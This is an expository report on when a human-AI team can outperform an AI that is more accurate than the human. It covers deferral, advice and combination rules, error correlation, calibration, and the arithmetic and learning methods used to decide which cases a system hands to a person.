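# Human-AI teams when the AI is more accurate than the human

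## What it means for a team to beat its more accurate member

A human-AI team is a person and an AI system that both contribute to the same decision, such as a radiologist and an image classifier reading one X-ray, or a moderator and a filter judging one post. On a growing number of such tasks, the AI alone is right more often than the people who work with it. If an AI reads 90 out of 100 chest scans correctly and a doctor reads only 75 of the same scans correctly, should the doctor read scans at all?

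If the hospital sends scans to the doctor at random, they will come back with more mistakes than the AI would have made, because the doctor is less accurate on average. But the two together could get more than 90 right if the doctor is right on some of the AI's ten mistakes and the hospital has a way of finding those scans. Both conditions are hard to meet, and much of the research on the subject concerns one or the other.

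### Two yardsticks

Suppose the doctor now reads every scan with the AI's answer on the screen, and gets 85 right. That is ten better than the doctor alone and five worse than the AI alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, keep the two comparisons apart. A team that beats the unaided human shows augmentation. A team that beats both the human alone and the AI alone shows what they call synergy and what many other researchers call complementarity. Hemmer, Schemmer and colleagues (2025), in *Complementarity in human-AI collaboration*, write the condition for complementarity in terms of loss, a measure of average error:

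L(team) < min{ L(human), L(AI) }

With the AI at 90 and the doctor at 75, augmentation starts at 76 correct scans and complementarity at 91.

A human-AI team can be more accurate than the human alone but less accurate than the AI alone. In an experiment that Vaccaro and colleagues describe, people tried to spot fake hotel reviews with help from an AI that was right 73% of the time. People were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI. That is an augmentation of 14 percentage points, but the team was still 4 points less accurate than the AI alone. The experimenters ran the same design on photographs of birds, with the AI again at 73%. People scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI, so the team was more accurate than either the people or the AI alone.

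When an AI could do the work alone, the right measure is complementarity, whether the team beats both the AI and the human, because the realistic alternative to the team is the AI and not the unaided doctor. If the AI alone reads 90 scans correctly and the team reads 85, the hospital is paying for a doctor and getting five fewer correct scans. Where law, ethics or safety rules out full automation, the right measure is still augmentation, whether the team beats the unaided human. The hospital can't use the AI alone in that case, so the team's 85 is a real improvement on the doctor's 75.

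Experimenters often measure only augmentation. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, collected 1,955 effect sizes (measured differences between two conditions) from 420 papers on generative AI, but only 171 came from experiments that also tested the AI alone. Across the whole collection, teams did better than people alone. Within the 171, teams did worse than their better member, as the 2024 meta-analysis had found for mostly older systems. A report that AI raised doctors' accuracy therefore doesn't establish whether doctors using the AI were more accurate than the AI alone.

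### Three working arrangements

*Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues, 2026) traces the vast majority of teaming methods to three workflows: delegation, assistance and combination. In this report, the terms for these are deferral, advice and combination rule, respectively.

| Arrangement | Who answers | What the person sees | Whose answer stands |
|---|---|---|---|
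| Deferral | The AI on most cases, the person on the deferred cases | Only the deferred cases, with or without the AI's answer | The AI's on the cases it keeps, the person's on the rest |
| Advice | Both, on every case | Every case, with the AI's answer | The person's |
| Combination rule | Both, on every case, independently | Every case, without the AI's answer | The output of a fixed formula |

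Online platforms use deferral when a model removes posts that clearly break the rules and passes ambiguous ones to a moderator, who can consider their cultural context. Researchers study advice far more than any other arrangement. One example is a radiologist who consults an image classifier before signing a report. Combination rules are rarer. In one astronomy project, volunteers and a neural network each classified images that might show a supernova, and a rule combined their classifications.

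A result from one way of combining people and AI does not carry over to another, even when the task and the AI are the same. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) reports an experiment in which online participants judged whether statements based on Wikipedia were true. The AI was OpenAI's GPT-4o, a leading model at the time of the experiment in 2024. GPT-4o alone classified 73.3% of the statements correctly, and people without it classified 68.9% correctly. People who saw its assessment of every statement and then decided for themselves reached 72.3%. Other participants had reached 73.5% in an earlier round of the same arrangement, so the cautious conclusion is that advice brought no gain over the AI alone. When GPT-4o decided the statements on which it was confident and people decided the rest, accuracy rose to 74.7%, or 74.9% if people also saw the AI's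 assessment. A formula fitted to both the AI's and people's assessments did about as well, at 75.3%, although the people had seen the AI's assessment before giving their own.

Someone who ran only the advice version would conclude that people add nothing to this AI, but in the deferral version the team beat the AI alone. The gain was small, at most 1.6 points, but statistically clear.

In *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data*, Sun, Strong and Noble (2026) found a larger spread in accuracy on chest X-rays. The AI alone was right on 92.0% of the findings, radiologists alone on 91.9%, and radiologists with AI guidance on 92.3%. Plain deferral also reached 92.0%, no better than the AI alone. Accuracy rose to 97.5% when the system could also hand a case to the radiologist together with the AI's guidance. This gain deserves some caution because it rests on 324 images, and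 because the researchers merged the readings of radiologists who had read different images into a single artificial expert.

It also rests on a replay, in which the researchers used existing readings to compute what a team would have scored. This is common in work on deferral. *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (2021) points out that the people who produced such data did not know they were part of a human-AI team. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) hypothesizes that merely telling people the AI has withheld some of its answers can change their decisions. Agarwal and colleagues tested deferral live, on people who received only the deferred statements, so their smaller gain is the better guide to what happens when someone deploys such a system.

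### The four outcomes

If the doctor and the AI answer independently, every scan falls into one of four cells. The numbers below are one possible set that fits the totals of 90 and 75.

| | Doctor right | Doctor wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AI right** | 70 | 20 | 90 |
| **AI wrong** | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| **Total** | 75 | 25 | 100 |

The doctor's independent answers can improve on the AI's only for the five scans that the doctor alone gets right. These scans make up 5% of all cases, which is called the human-only-correct share. Someone who always knew which of two conflicting answers to take would score 95. If the hospital prefers the doctor's answer in the wrong cases, it could lose up to 20 scans that only the AI gets right. The two accuracy totals don't determine the human-only-correct share. With the AI at 90 and the doctor at 75, the doctor alone could be right on anywhere from zero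 to ten scans.

Hemmer and colleagues describe a case with 25 decisions in which the AI gets 13 wrong, the human gets 15 wrong, and both are wrong on 5. The human is right on 8 of the AI's 13 errors. They treat the other 5 as a separate kind of potential, which the team could realise only through a real exchange between the two. In their illustration, a radiologist suspects a malignant cancer, the AI outputs "no cancer", and comparing the grounds for each leads to the correct diagnosis of a benign one. This can rarely happen in a yes/no task, because when both are wrong they give the same answer, so no disagreement prompts a second look.

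They then imagine a team that makes 9 errors on these decisions. It rescues 3 of the 8 and solves 3 of the 5, but it also gets 2 decisions wrong that the AI had right, for a net gain of 4. Any team's accuracy reflects both the errors it corrects and the new ones it introduces, so a small net gain can hide many new errors.

Beating the better member can mean two things. The usual benchmark is the score of the member with the better average, which is 90 in the table. Ferrario (2026), in *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, uses a stricter benchmark, the score from taking the better answer on every case, which is 95. He proves that a team that always selects one of the two answers can never exceed the stricter benchmark. A team with 94 correct scans fails by that standard. A hospital deciding whether to involve the doctor needs the usual benchmark,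 because nobody knows beforehand which of two conflicting answers is right. Complementarity here means beating the usual benchmark.

### Error correlation, confidence and calibration

Error correlation measures how far the human and the AI are wrong on the same cases. For the table above it is

(0.05 − 0.10 × 0.25) / √(0.10 × 0.90 × 0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.19

where 0.05 is the share of scans that both get wrong, and 0.10 and 0.25 are the two error rates. At a correlation of zero the doctor would on average be right on 7.5 of the AI's ten mistakes. At 0.58, the highest value these error rates allow, the doctor misses every scan that the AI misses, and no way of choosing between the two answers can beat 90. Agarwal and colleagues measured something closely related, the correlation between people's and GPT-4o's probability assessments among statements with the same correct answer. It was 0.20 for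 false statements and 0.13 for true ones, so the two were far from duplicating each other.

Hemmer and colleagues name two sources of low correlation. One side may have information that the other lacks, as when a radiologist has spoken to the patient and the AI has only the image, or both may have the same information and process it differently. If neither holds, the team is unlikely to beat its more accurate member. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models people who overlook that their information overlaps with the AI's. In this model, when the overlap is severe, the AI alone becomes the best choice as soon as its ability exceeds the human's. If people accounted for the overlap perfectly, they would always add something.

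Even if a cell contains many scans, it is useless unless someone can identify which scans are in it. The usual clue is confidence, the probability an agent assigns to its own answer being right. An AI might be 97% confident in its answer for one scan and 55% confident for another. Confidence is calibrated if it matches accuracy, so that 80% of the answers given with 80% confidence are right. In symbols, P(right | confidence = c) = c.

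Even when an AI is perfectly calibrated, its confidence may not indicate which of its answers are wrong. This would happen if it were 90% confident in its answer on each of the 100 scans and got ten wrong. Nalisnick and colleagues note that calibration is always relative to some grouping of the cases, and that it is less useful when the groups are coarser. People are often poorly calibrated even across coarse groups. In the fact-checking experiment, 29% of the statements that participants marked as definitely false were true, and 16% of those they marked as definitely true were false.

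Well-calibrated confidence scores also do not reliably help people who receive advice from an AI. Nalisnick and colleagues cite one set of user studies in which people tended to do better when the AI's stated confidence was skewed, and another in which confidence scores helped whether or not they were calibrated. This may be because the AI's confidence reflects only the AI's inputs. A doctor with additional information about the patient needs to know how reliable the AI is given that information, which an ordinary calibrated score does not show.

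### More accurate at what, and than whom

A claim that an AI is more accurate than a human needs to specify the task, the cases, the people and how answers are marked. The AI's accuracy was 73% on both hotel reviews and birds, which was well above people's accuracy on the reviews but below it on the birds. The ranking can also change between groups of cases within a single task. In the X-ray data, the AI and the radiologists were practically level overall but not disease by disease. A system given only the disease in question chose among the AI, the radiologist and the guided radiologist well enough to reach the full 97.5%. Conditional accuracy, the share of correct answers within a stated group of cases, is therefore what matters for a team. The ranking also depends on which people are compared, since an AI that is 90% accurate is stronger than a doctor at 75% but weaker than a specialist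 at 95%.

Complementarity depends on the cases that only the human got right, and wrong labels can distort that count. Agarwal and colleagues later ran GPT-5.6 Sol, a much newer OpenAI model, on their statements and scored it at 86.4%. When they checked 20 of its supposed errors by hand, they found that the official label was wrong or ambiguous in 12. If the label is wrong on a scan that the AI read correctly and the doctor did not, the scan is counted as one that only the doctor got right. If two of the five scans in that group were mislabelled this way, the doctor would look considerably more useful than he is.

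Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, doubt that complementarity should be the goal. One can compute it only once the correct answers are known. It doesn't measure the size of a gain or the resources needed to achieve it, and two poor performers can achieve it by being less bad together. They start instead from reliabilism, the philosophical view that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. A patient cannot check whether the doctor and the AI are right this time. But if the two together have outperformed either one alone in the past, working in the same way on the same task, the patient has some reason to think the process is reliable.

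On this view, complementarity is "evidential rather than constitutive" of reliability. A doctor who simply passed on a perfect AI's answers would be part of a reliable process, even though no team could beat that AI. An update to the AI can also invalidate earlier evidence of complementarity, and new evidence may not be worth collecting. The three philosophers describe a forensic examiner who compares voice recordings with a software tool. She and the tool usually agree, and each further round of checking takes time the laboratory lacks and must be defended under cross-examination in court. The laboratory welcomes an occasional gain in accuracy when it takes little extra work, but does not organise its work around getting more.

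## When a less accurate person can still raise accuracy

Suppose the hospital now has 1,000 scans. The AI alone would read 900 of them correctly, and the doctor alone 750. The hospital defers 100 hard scans to the doctor and lets the AI decide the rest. The AI would have read only 60 of those 100 correctly. If the doctor gets 70 of them right, the hospital gets 910 correct scans in total, ten more than with the AI alone. If he gets 55 right, the total is 895.

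A doctor who gets 70 of these scans right raises the total, even though he is less accurate on them than on scans in general and far below the AI's usual 90%. This is because the AI is right on only 60% of these scans.

### The gain from deferral

The same arithmetic works for any task. Let d be the share of cases that the system defers, and k the AI's accuracy on the cases it keeps. Let a and h be the accuracy of the AI and of the human on the deferred cases. Then

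accuracy(AI) = (1 − d) × k + d × a

accuracy(team) = (1 − d) × k + d × h

The cases that the AI keeps contribute the same amount to both lines, so they cancel when one line is subtracted from the other:

accuracy(team) = accuracy(AI) + d × (h − a)

In the example, this gives 0.90 + 0.10 × (0.70 − 0.60) = 0.91. The formula doesn't include the doctor's overall accuracy, so a doctor who could read only 650 of the 1,000 scans correctly would also bring the total to 910 if they still got 70 of the deferred ones right. The AI's overall accuracy sets the starting point, but whether deferral helps depends only on whether the doctor is more accurate than the AI on the deferred scans. If the hospital picked the 100 scans at random, the AI would get about 90 of them right and the doctor about 75, and the total would fall to about 885.

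*A Causal Framework for Evaluating Deferring Systems* (Palomba, Pugnana and colleagues, 2024) proves the same identity by treating deferral like a medical treatment. It compares the human's answers on the deferred cases with the answers the AI would have given. Its test on galaxy images is the most relevant here because the AI was more accurate than the people. When the system deferred more than about 30% of the images, accuracy fell below that of the AI alone. When it deferred 10%, the people were 9.6 percentage points more accurate than the AI on the deferred images, which would raise overall accuracy by about one point. That estimate was not statistically significant after a strict correction for running hundreds of tests, so it is weak evidence of a gain.

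Deferring some cases can lower the team's accuracy even if the person is more accurate than the AI on deferred cases overall. Suppose the hospital defers 50 more scans, and the doctor gets 35 of them right where the AI would have got 40. The total number of correct readings drops from 910 to 905. The team still beats the AI, and the doctor is still more accurate than the AI across all 150 deferred scans, but the team would have been more accurate if the hospital had deferred only the first 100. The person's advantage can also differ between groups of patients. On one set of chest X-rays, with 20% of cases deferred, Palomba and colleagues found that people were 26 points more accurate than the AI on the deferred cases of male patients. For female patients, the difference was smaller and statistically indistinguishable from zero.

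### How large the gain can be

When the doctor and the AI are both right on a deferred scan, or both wrong, it makes no difference to accuracy who decides. Only the remaining deferred scans count:

gain = share deferred where only the human is right − share deferred where only the AI is right

The gain can therefore never exceed the human-only-correct share. The cases in that share are all among those the human gets right, and also all among the AI's errors. When the AI is the more accurate of the two, this means

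0 ≤ human-only-correct share ≤ the smaller of human accuracy and the AI's error rate

The lower limit is zero because the AI could also be right on every case the human gets right. For the 1,000 scans, the upper limit is 100. If the errors were independent, only the doctor would be right on 75 scans, and perfect deferral would bring the total correct to 975.

In *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026) call such cases "broken leg" cases, a term from the psychologist Paul Meehl. In Meehl's example, a formula predicts that a man will go to the cinema tonight, but an observer knows that he has just broken his leg and correctly predicts that he won't. In their medical version, the human must sometimes catch a disease that the AI misses and sometimes reject one of its false alarms. If the human's and the AI's answers are independent given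 the patient's true condition, and both sometimes err, such cases always exist, but they are hard to find.

Disagreement alone is a poor guide to when the hospital should use the doctor's answer instead of the AI's. If their errors are independent, the doctor and the AI disagree on 300 of the 1,000 scans. The doctor is right on 75 of these and the AI on 225. If the hospital took the doctor's answer every time they disagreed, it would get 750 scans right, the same number as the doctor alone.

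Confidence is a better guide, but even calibrated confidence can fail. Suppose the doctor is 95% confident about each of 100 scans and is calibrated, so he gets 95 right. The AI might disagree with him on exactly the five he gets wrong. A rule that follows the doctor whenever he is 95% confident would repeat all five errors. *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (Peng, Garg and Kleinberg, 2024) proves a general version of this for yes/no decisions. The theorem covers every fixed rule that turns the calibrated probabilities of two or more parties into one answer. Unless the rule essentially always follows the same party, it will do worse than the least accurate party in some situation. The only exception is that the rule can defer to a party that is completely certain, since a calibrated party is always right when it is certain.

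This is a worst-case result, and such rules can work well in many real situations, but nobody can know from calibration alone that they will. According to Peng and colleagues, combinations can succeed when the human's and the AI's errors are independent, or when past cases record both answers along with the correct one. Learned deferral rules use such records. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) points out that if a rule defers only the AI's least confident answers, people may never see the cases where the AI is confident and wrong.

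### When the person can add nothing

Sometimes no method of choosing cases can help. Suppose the doctor and the AI both receive the same input x, such as an image, and nothing else. Suppose also that the AI always gives the answer that is most probable for that input. Let p(y | x) be the probability that y is the correct answer for input x, and q(y | x) the probability that the doctor answers y. Since the doctor has no other information, his answer can't depend on the truth except through x. His chance of being right is therefore

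Σ q(y | x) × p(y | x) ≤ max p(y | x)

The left side is a weighted average of the probabilities p(y | x), and an average can't exceed the largest of them. The right side is the AI's chance of being right. The left side therefore can't exceed the right side for any input, or for any group of cases defined by the input. So h − a is zero or negative for every such group, and deferral can't raise accuracy.

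The human-only-correct share can still be large. If 100 patients have scans that look exactly alike and 60 of them have the disease, an AI that answers "disease" every time gets 60 right. A doctor who answers "no disease" every time gets the other 40 right, so the human-only-correct share is 40%. But no rule that uses only the images could pick out those 40 patients. To be useful, a person must have some reason other than luck for being right where the AI is wrong.

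The proof makes two assumptions, and a person can raise accuracy only if one of them fails. Either the person has information that the AI lacks, or the AI does not make the best use of the information they share. These cases match the two sources of low error correlation that Hemmer and colleagues call information asymmetry and capability asymmetry.

In *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025) measure the most that a human's decisions could add to an AI's predictions. This is the difference between the best result anyone could achieve using both and the best result anyone could achieve using the AI's predictions alone. The difference is small if the human's decisions contain little relevant information, or if the AI's predictions already reflect that information.

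### Information the AI lacks

Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, looked for such information in the records of 3,617 patients who came to emergency rooms with gastrointestinal bleeding. A standard risk score uses nine characteristics, such as pulse and blood pressure. A rule that admitted every patient with a score above 7 would have been right for 79% of the patients, while the physicians' decisions to admit or discharge were right for 55%. The physicians were less accurate partly because they were more cautious. They admitted 99% of the patients who turned out to need hospital care, whereas the rule would have admitted 73%.

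The researchers then paired patients who were identical on all nine characteristics. If the physicians knew nothing useful beyond the score's inputs, their decisions within these pairs would be unrelated to which patient needed care. In 44 of 1,000 pairs, physicians admitted one patient and discharged the other, and only one of the two needed care. They admitted the right patient in 42 of those 44. They may, for instance, have asked about blood thinners, which make severe bleeding more likely but are not part of the score.

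So physicians who were much less accurate than a simple rule still had information that no algorithm could extract from the rule's nine inputs. Alur and colleagues did not test whether a team would have exceeded 79%. The count may also overstate how much the physicians knew, because patients were counted as needing care if they had an urgent procedure in hospital, and admitted patients are more likely to have one. A different specialist typically decided on these procedures, which reduces the problem.

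Hemmer and colleagues deliberately gave some participants information that an AI lacked. The AI estimated the prices of 15 houses from their location, size, and number of bedrooms and bathrooms. All participants saw the same data, and about half also saw a photograph of each house. Participants first gave their own estimate, then saw the AI's and chose a final price.

| Average error in dollars | Without photograph | With photograph |
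|---|---|---|
| People alone | 251,282 | 200,510 |
| AI alone | 163,080 | 163,080 |
| People with AI advice | 160,095 | 148,009 |

On their own, people were much less accurate than the AI, even with the photograph. But they improved on the AI's estimates by about $15,000 per house when they had the photograph, compared with a statistically insignificant $3,000 or so when they didn't. The AI never received the photographs, and an AI that could use them might have closed part of the gap.

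### Shared information that the AI uses imperfectly

In a second experiment by Hemmer and colleagues, people and AI classified 15 distorted photographs using the same information. The researchers trained two AI models that each misclassified 26.7% of the images, while people working alone misclassified about 30%. One model tended to fail on the same images as people. They trained the other partly on human answers so that it learned to classify images that people found hard.

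| | Ordinary AI | AI trained to complement people |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 73.3% | 73.3% |
| Human-only-correct share | 6.4% | 24.8% |
| Highest accuracy from choosing between the two answers | 79.7% | 98.1% |
| People with AI advice | 75.3% | 85.4% |

People could thus contribute much more with one AI model than with the other, although the two were equally accurate on the 15 images. But the researchers had picked those images so that the models would tie. Making the AI a better partner had made it less accurate on its own, and on the full set of test images the complementary model was wrong 33.8% of the time, compared with 26.7% for the ordinary one.

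The evidence from radiology is less encouraging than it first appears. Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, compared three radiologists with eight leading AI models at detecting a partly or fully collapsed lung on 500 chest X-rays. Both the radiologists and the models had only the X-rays. On 148 of the images (29.6%), all eight models gave a positive answer. Every radiologist did better than every model on these images, as measured by the Matthews correlation coefficient, which tracks how closely answers match the truth. But a model that always gives the same answer scores zero on this measure, so the radiologists only had to score above zero to do better.

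The published rates imply that the models were right on 106 of the 148 images, and the three radiologists on 107, 97 and 107. The first radiologist corrected 18 false alarms but missed 17 patients whom the models had identified, so deferring all 148 images to this radiologist would have added one correct answer. The radiologists' answers contained information that the models had not used, but replacing all the models' answers with a radiologist's would have raised accuracy very little at best.

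Alur and colleagues note that an AI is the best choice for every group of patients only if it gives the best possible prediction for every input, and that no one can learn such an AI from a finite amount of data. Real systems therefore leave some room for improvement, but whether a less accurate person can make that improvement depends on the task.

### Knowledge that changes the answer

Extra knowledge improves accuracy only if it changes the answer. Suppose the AI puts the probability of disease at 90%, and the doctor's examination of the patient correctly lowers it to 70%. The estimate is now better, but the best answer is still "disease". The examination would change the answer only if it lowered the probability below 50%.

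*Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value* (Shah, Mandal and Azhar, 2026) proves in general that consulting a person has no value if no answer the person might give would change the best choice, however much the person improves the prediction. The paper defines the value of consulting a person as the expected loss from sticking with the AI's choice after learning what the person thinks.

The point at which the choice changes depends on how much each kind of error counts. The researchers combined an AI model's chest X-ray predictions with the readings of five radiologists for five conditions, giving 25 radiologist-condition pairs. When all errors counted equally, as they do in a measure of accuracy, the more the radiologist improved the prediction in a case, the more estimated value consulting them tended to have for the decision. This held in all 25 pairs, with an average correlation of 0.48.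 When the same readings were used but a false alarm counted five times as much as a missed disease, consulting the radiologist had no estimated value in 18 of the 25 pairs.

### Each party needs a region of advantage

*Human-Algorithm Collaboration* (Donahue, Chouldechova and Kenthapadi, 2022) divides a task into regions, within which the human and the AI each have a constant average error. It assumes that the team's error in each region lies between the human's and the AI's. The team then can't be more accurate overall than both of its members if one of them is at least as good as the other in every region. So a less accurate person can raise the team's accuracy above the AI's only if they are better than the AI in at least one region.

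Having such a region is not enough. In their example, doctors and an AI grade the severity of a disease in two equally large groups of patients. The doctors are off by 0.75 grades on average and the AI by 0.50.

| | Doctors' error, groups 1 and 2 | AI's error, groups 1 and 2 | Weight on doctors, groups 1 and 2 | Team's average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors have most weight where they are worse | 1.00 and 0.50 | 0.35 and 0.65 | 0.90 and 0.10 | 0.79 |
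| Doctors have most weight where they are better | 1.00 and 0.50 | 0.35 and 0.65 | 0.25 and 0.75 | 0.53 |
| Same weights, larger differences between groups | 1.15 and 0.35 | 0.20 and 0.80 | 0.25 and 0.75 | 0.45 |

The doctors are more accurate than the AI in group 2 in every row, but only the last team beats the AI. Given the errors in the first two rows, a team that relied entirely on whichever was more accurate in each group would have had an average error of 0.43. Those two teams failed to beat the AI because of how they weighted the answers.

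Donahue and colleagues give the exact condition for complementarity when the AI is better on average:

average weight on the human × (human's overall error − AI's overall error) < Cov(weight on the human, AI's error − human's error)

The covariance on the right is large when the team gives the human more weight in the regions where the AI does worse than the human. It has to be large enough to make up for the human's lower average accuracy. Under deferral, the human's weight is one for deferred cases and zero for all others, so the condition reduces to h > a, the same requirement as in the gain formula. Donahue and colleagues construct an example in which the team achieves complementarity even though the human and the AI both do worse in the same region.

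Their result does not cover every kind of team. If one party's estimate is too high and the other's is too low, their average can be closer to the truth than either. Ferrario proves that weighted averages of numerical predictions can beat even the better prediction on each case. Deferral can't do this, because the final answer always comes from one party.

### What each corrected error costs

Accuracy figures leave out the doctor's time. The number of cases a person must review for each error that the team avoids, after subtracting any new errors, is

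reviews per net corrected error = 1 / (h − a)

In the opening example, the doctor reviews 100 scans and corrects a net ten errors, or one for every ten reviews. If each review takes six minutes, avoiding one error takes an hour of the doctor's time. If the doctor also reviews the 50 scans on which they are less accurate than the AI, each net corrected error takes 30 reviews.

Palomba and colleagues found that people were slightly more accurate than the AI overall on the hate-speech posts and the everyday images, while the AI was more accurate on the galaxy images.

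| Task | Share deferred | Human minus AI accuracy on deferred cases | Gain over the AI alone | Reviews per net corrected error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate-speech posts | 10% | 29.5 points | 3.0 points | 3.4 |
| Everyday images | 10% | 26.5 points | 2.7 points | 3.8 |
| Chest X-rays | 20% | 20.9 points | 4.2 points | 4.8 |
| Galaxy images | 10% | 9.6 points | 1.0 point | 10 |
| Galaxy images | 20% | 6.8 points | 1.4 points | 15 |

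For the galaxy images, deferring 20% instead of 10% gives a larger estimated gain, but each corrected error takes more human reviews. For the collapsed-lung X-rays, the best two radiologists would have had to review all 148 images to gain one correct answer.

The same calculation works for advice, where the person reviews every case. In the image experiment by Hemmer and colleagues, it took about 52 reviews to avoid one error with the ordinary AI and about 8 with the complementary one. Whether that much reviewing is worthwhile depends on how serious an error is. Ten reviews may be worthwhile to avoid missing a cancer, but not to avoid mislabelling a galaxy.

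### Necessary conditions

A less accurate person can raise accuracy through deferral only if all of these hold:

- The person is right on some cases that the AI gets wrong.
- This is due to more than luck: the person has relevant information that the AI lacks, or the AI makes imperfect use of the information they share.
- The system can pick out, before anyone knows the correct answers, a group of cases on which the person is more accurate than the AI.
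- On that group, the person's answers correct more of the AI's errors than they introduce.

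## How a system decides which cases to hand over

In the example with 1,000 scans, the doctor raised the total from 900 to 910 because the hospital gave him the right 100. A real hospital must pick those scans before anyone knows the correct answers. The simplest method is a confidence threshold, where the system defers every case on which the AI's confidence falls below a fixed number.

### Two curves

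Handing scans to the doctor raises accuracy only at the levels of AI confidence where the doctor is right more often than the AI on those same scans. If the AI is calibrated, its accuracy at each level equals its confidence, so handing over helps only when the doctor's accuracy on those scans is higher than the AI's confidence.

The table splits the 1,000 scans by the AI's confidence.

| AI's confidence | Scans | AI right | Doctor right |
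|---|---|---|---|
| 50–70% | 100 | 60 (60%) | 70 (70%) |
| 70–90% | 50 | 40 (80%) | 35 (70%) |
| 90–100% | 850 | 800 (94%) | 645 (76%) |

The doctor's curve is almost flat, while the AI's rises steeply, and they cross at a confidence of about 70%. A threshold at that point gives the hospital its 910 correct scans. A threshold of 90% would also hand over the 50 scans in the middle row, which lowered the total to 905 in the previous section.

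A threshold works only if lower confidence goes with lower accuracy. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) warns that this may not hold for language models, because their uncertainty is hard to estimate and calibrate. The hospital should also choose the threshold on different cases from those it uses to measure the team's accuracy. Otherwise, part of the measured gain may be luck. *Human-AI Complementarity* did not set aside separate cases, and calls this a key limitation of its method.

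### Why yes/no tasks leave less room

In a yes/no task, a calibrated AI is never less than 50% confident in its answer. If it gives "disease" a probability of 40%, it answers "no disease" with 60% confidence. Its accuracy is therefore at least 50% even on the scans where it is least confident, and a doctor who is right on 70% of those scans is at most 20 points better than the AI. With ten possible answers, the AI's confidence in its top answer can be as low as 10%, and the same doctor could be 60 points better.

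Few cases may lie that far to the left, though. Suppose a calibrated AI is 90% accurate overall, so its average confidence is also 90%, and a person is right on 70% of cases at every level of confidence. The person can add most if the AI is either completely certain or as uncertain as it can be. In a yes/no task, the AI could then be 50% confident on 20% of the cases, and deferring them would add 0.20 × (0.70 − 0.50), or 4 points. With ten answers, it could be 10% confident on 11.1% of the cases, and the gain would be 6.7 points. In general, for an AI with accuracy A, a person with accuracy h and a task with K possible answers:

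largest gain from a threshold = (1 − A) × (h − 1/K) / (1 − 1/K)

Real confidence scores are spread between the two extremes, so the gains are smaller in practice. Someone who is right half the time can add nothing in a yes/no task, but could add up to 4.4 points when there are ten possible answers. For a given person and task, the largest possible gain is proportional to the AI's error rate.

### The ideal rule

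A threshold doesn't account for how good the person is at a given case. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) proposed a method that does, called learning to defer. Its example is a model that detects melanoma, a skin cancer, but is unreliable on melanomas without pigment. A threshold would send those cases to a doctor, but if the doctor is even worse at recognising them, the model should answer despite its uncertainty.

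Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, express the goal as a loss with a term for the model and a term for the person, which can include a cost c for consulting them:

- loss on a kept case = 1 if the AI is wrong, 0 if it is right
- loss on a deferred case = c, plus 1 if the person is wrong

The value c is the burden of one review relative to that of one error. If c is 0.02, the hospital is willing to do up to 50 reviews to avoid one error.

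The best choice for an input x follows from comparing the two expected losses. If the AI gives the most probable answer, keeping the case has an expected loss of 1 − max p(y | x), where p(y | x) is again the probability that y is the correct answer. Deferring has an expected loss of 1 − P(human right | x) + c. So the ideal rule is:

defer if P(human right | x) − c > max p(y | x)

The system applies the gain formula from the previous section to each input separately. It hands an input to the person when the person's advantage over the AI on that input outweighs the burden of asking.

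Suppose the hospital has 200 scans, some of them faint, and c is 0.02. The AI is calibrated, and its confidence is 65% on the faint scans and 85% on the others. The doctor has examined the patients in the second group, so he has information that the AI lacks.

| | AI right | Doctor right | Threshold of 70% | Ideal rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 faint scans | 65 | 50 | Defer | Keep |
| 100 scans of patients the doctor has examined | 85 | 95 | Keep | Defer |
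| Total correct | 150 | 145 | 135 | 160 |

The threshold hands over the wrong group and gets 15 fewer scans right than the AI alone, while the ideal rule gets 10 more right. No other threshold would help, because any threshold high enough to hand over the second group also hands over the first, which leaves every scan to the doctor.

*When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) shows that a threshold does as well as the ideal rule at any given number of deferrals if ranking cases by the AI's chance of being right gives the same order as ranking them by how far that chance exceeds the other party's. The two orders match, for example, when the other party is equally accurate on every case.

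An experiment with two AI models illustrated the failure, with the second model standing in for the human expert. The first model recognised all kinds of images. The second was trained on every dog image but on only 2% or 4% of the others. A threshold based only on the first model's confidence sent the dog specialist many images that were not of dogs, and a rule that also used the specialist's confidence did clearly better. When the second model was trained on all the images, the two rules performed about equally well. The same problem arises with a doctor who has one narrow speciality.

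### Teaching a system to defer

Nobody knows the true probabilities in the ideal rule, so a system has to learn when to defer from past cases, each with an input, the person's answer and the correct answer. The deferral loss counts errors on these cases, which makes it hard to minimise directly. Engineers train neural networks through many small changes to their parameters, each in a direction that lowers the loss. A small change usually alters no answer and no deferral, so the count stays the same and cannot be used to choose a direction. Researchers therefore minimise a surrogate loss, a smooth function that stands in for the count.

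Mozannar and Sontag's surrogate treats "defer" as one more possible answer. In a yes/no task, the network produces three positive numbers that add up to one: q(disease), q(no disease) and q(defer). The system picks the option with the largest number. The loss on each past case is

−log q(correct answer) − r × log q(defer)

where r is 1 if the person was right and 0 if not. Training always pushes up the number for the correct answer, and also pushes up the number for deferring when the person was right. Let m be the person's chance of being right on input x. The average loss is smallest when

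q(y) = p(y | x) / (1 + m) and q(defer) = m / (1 + m)

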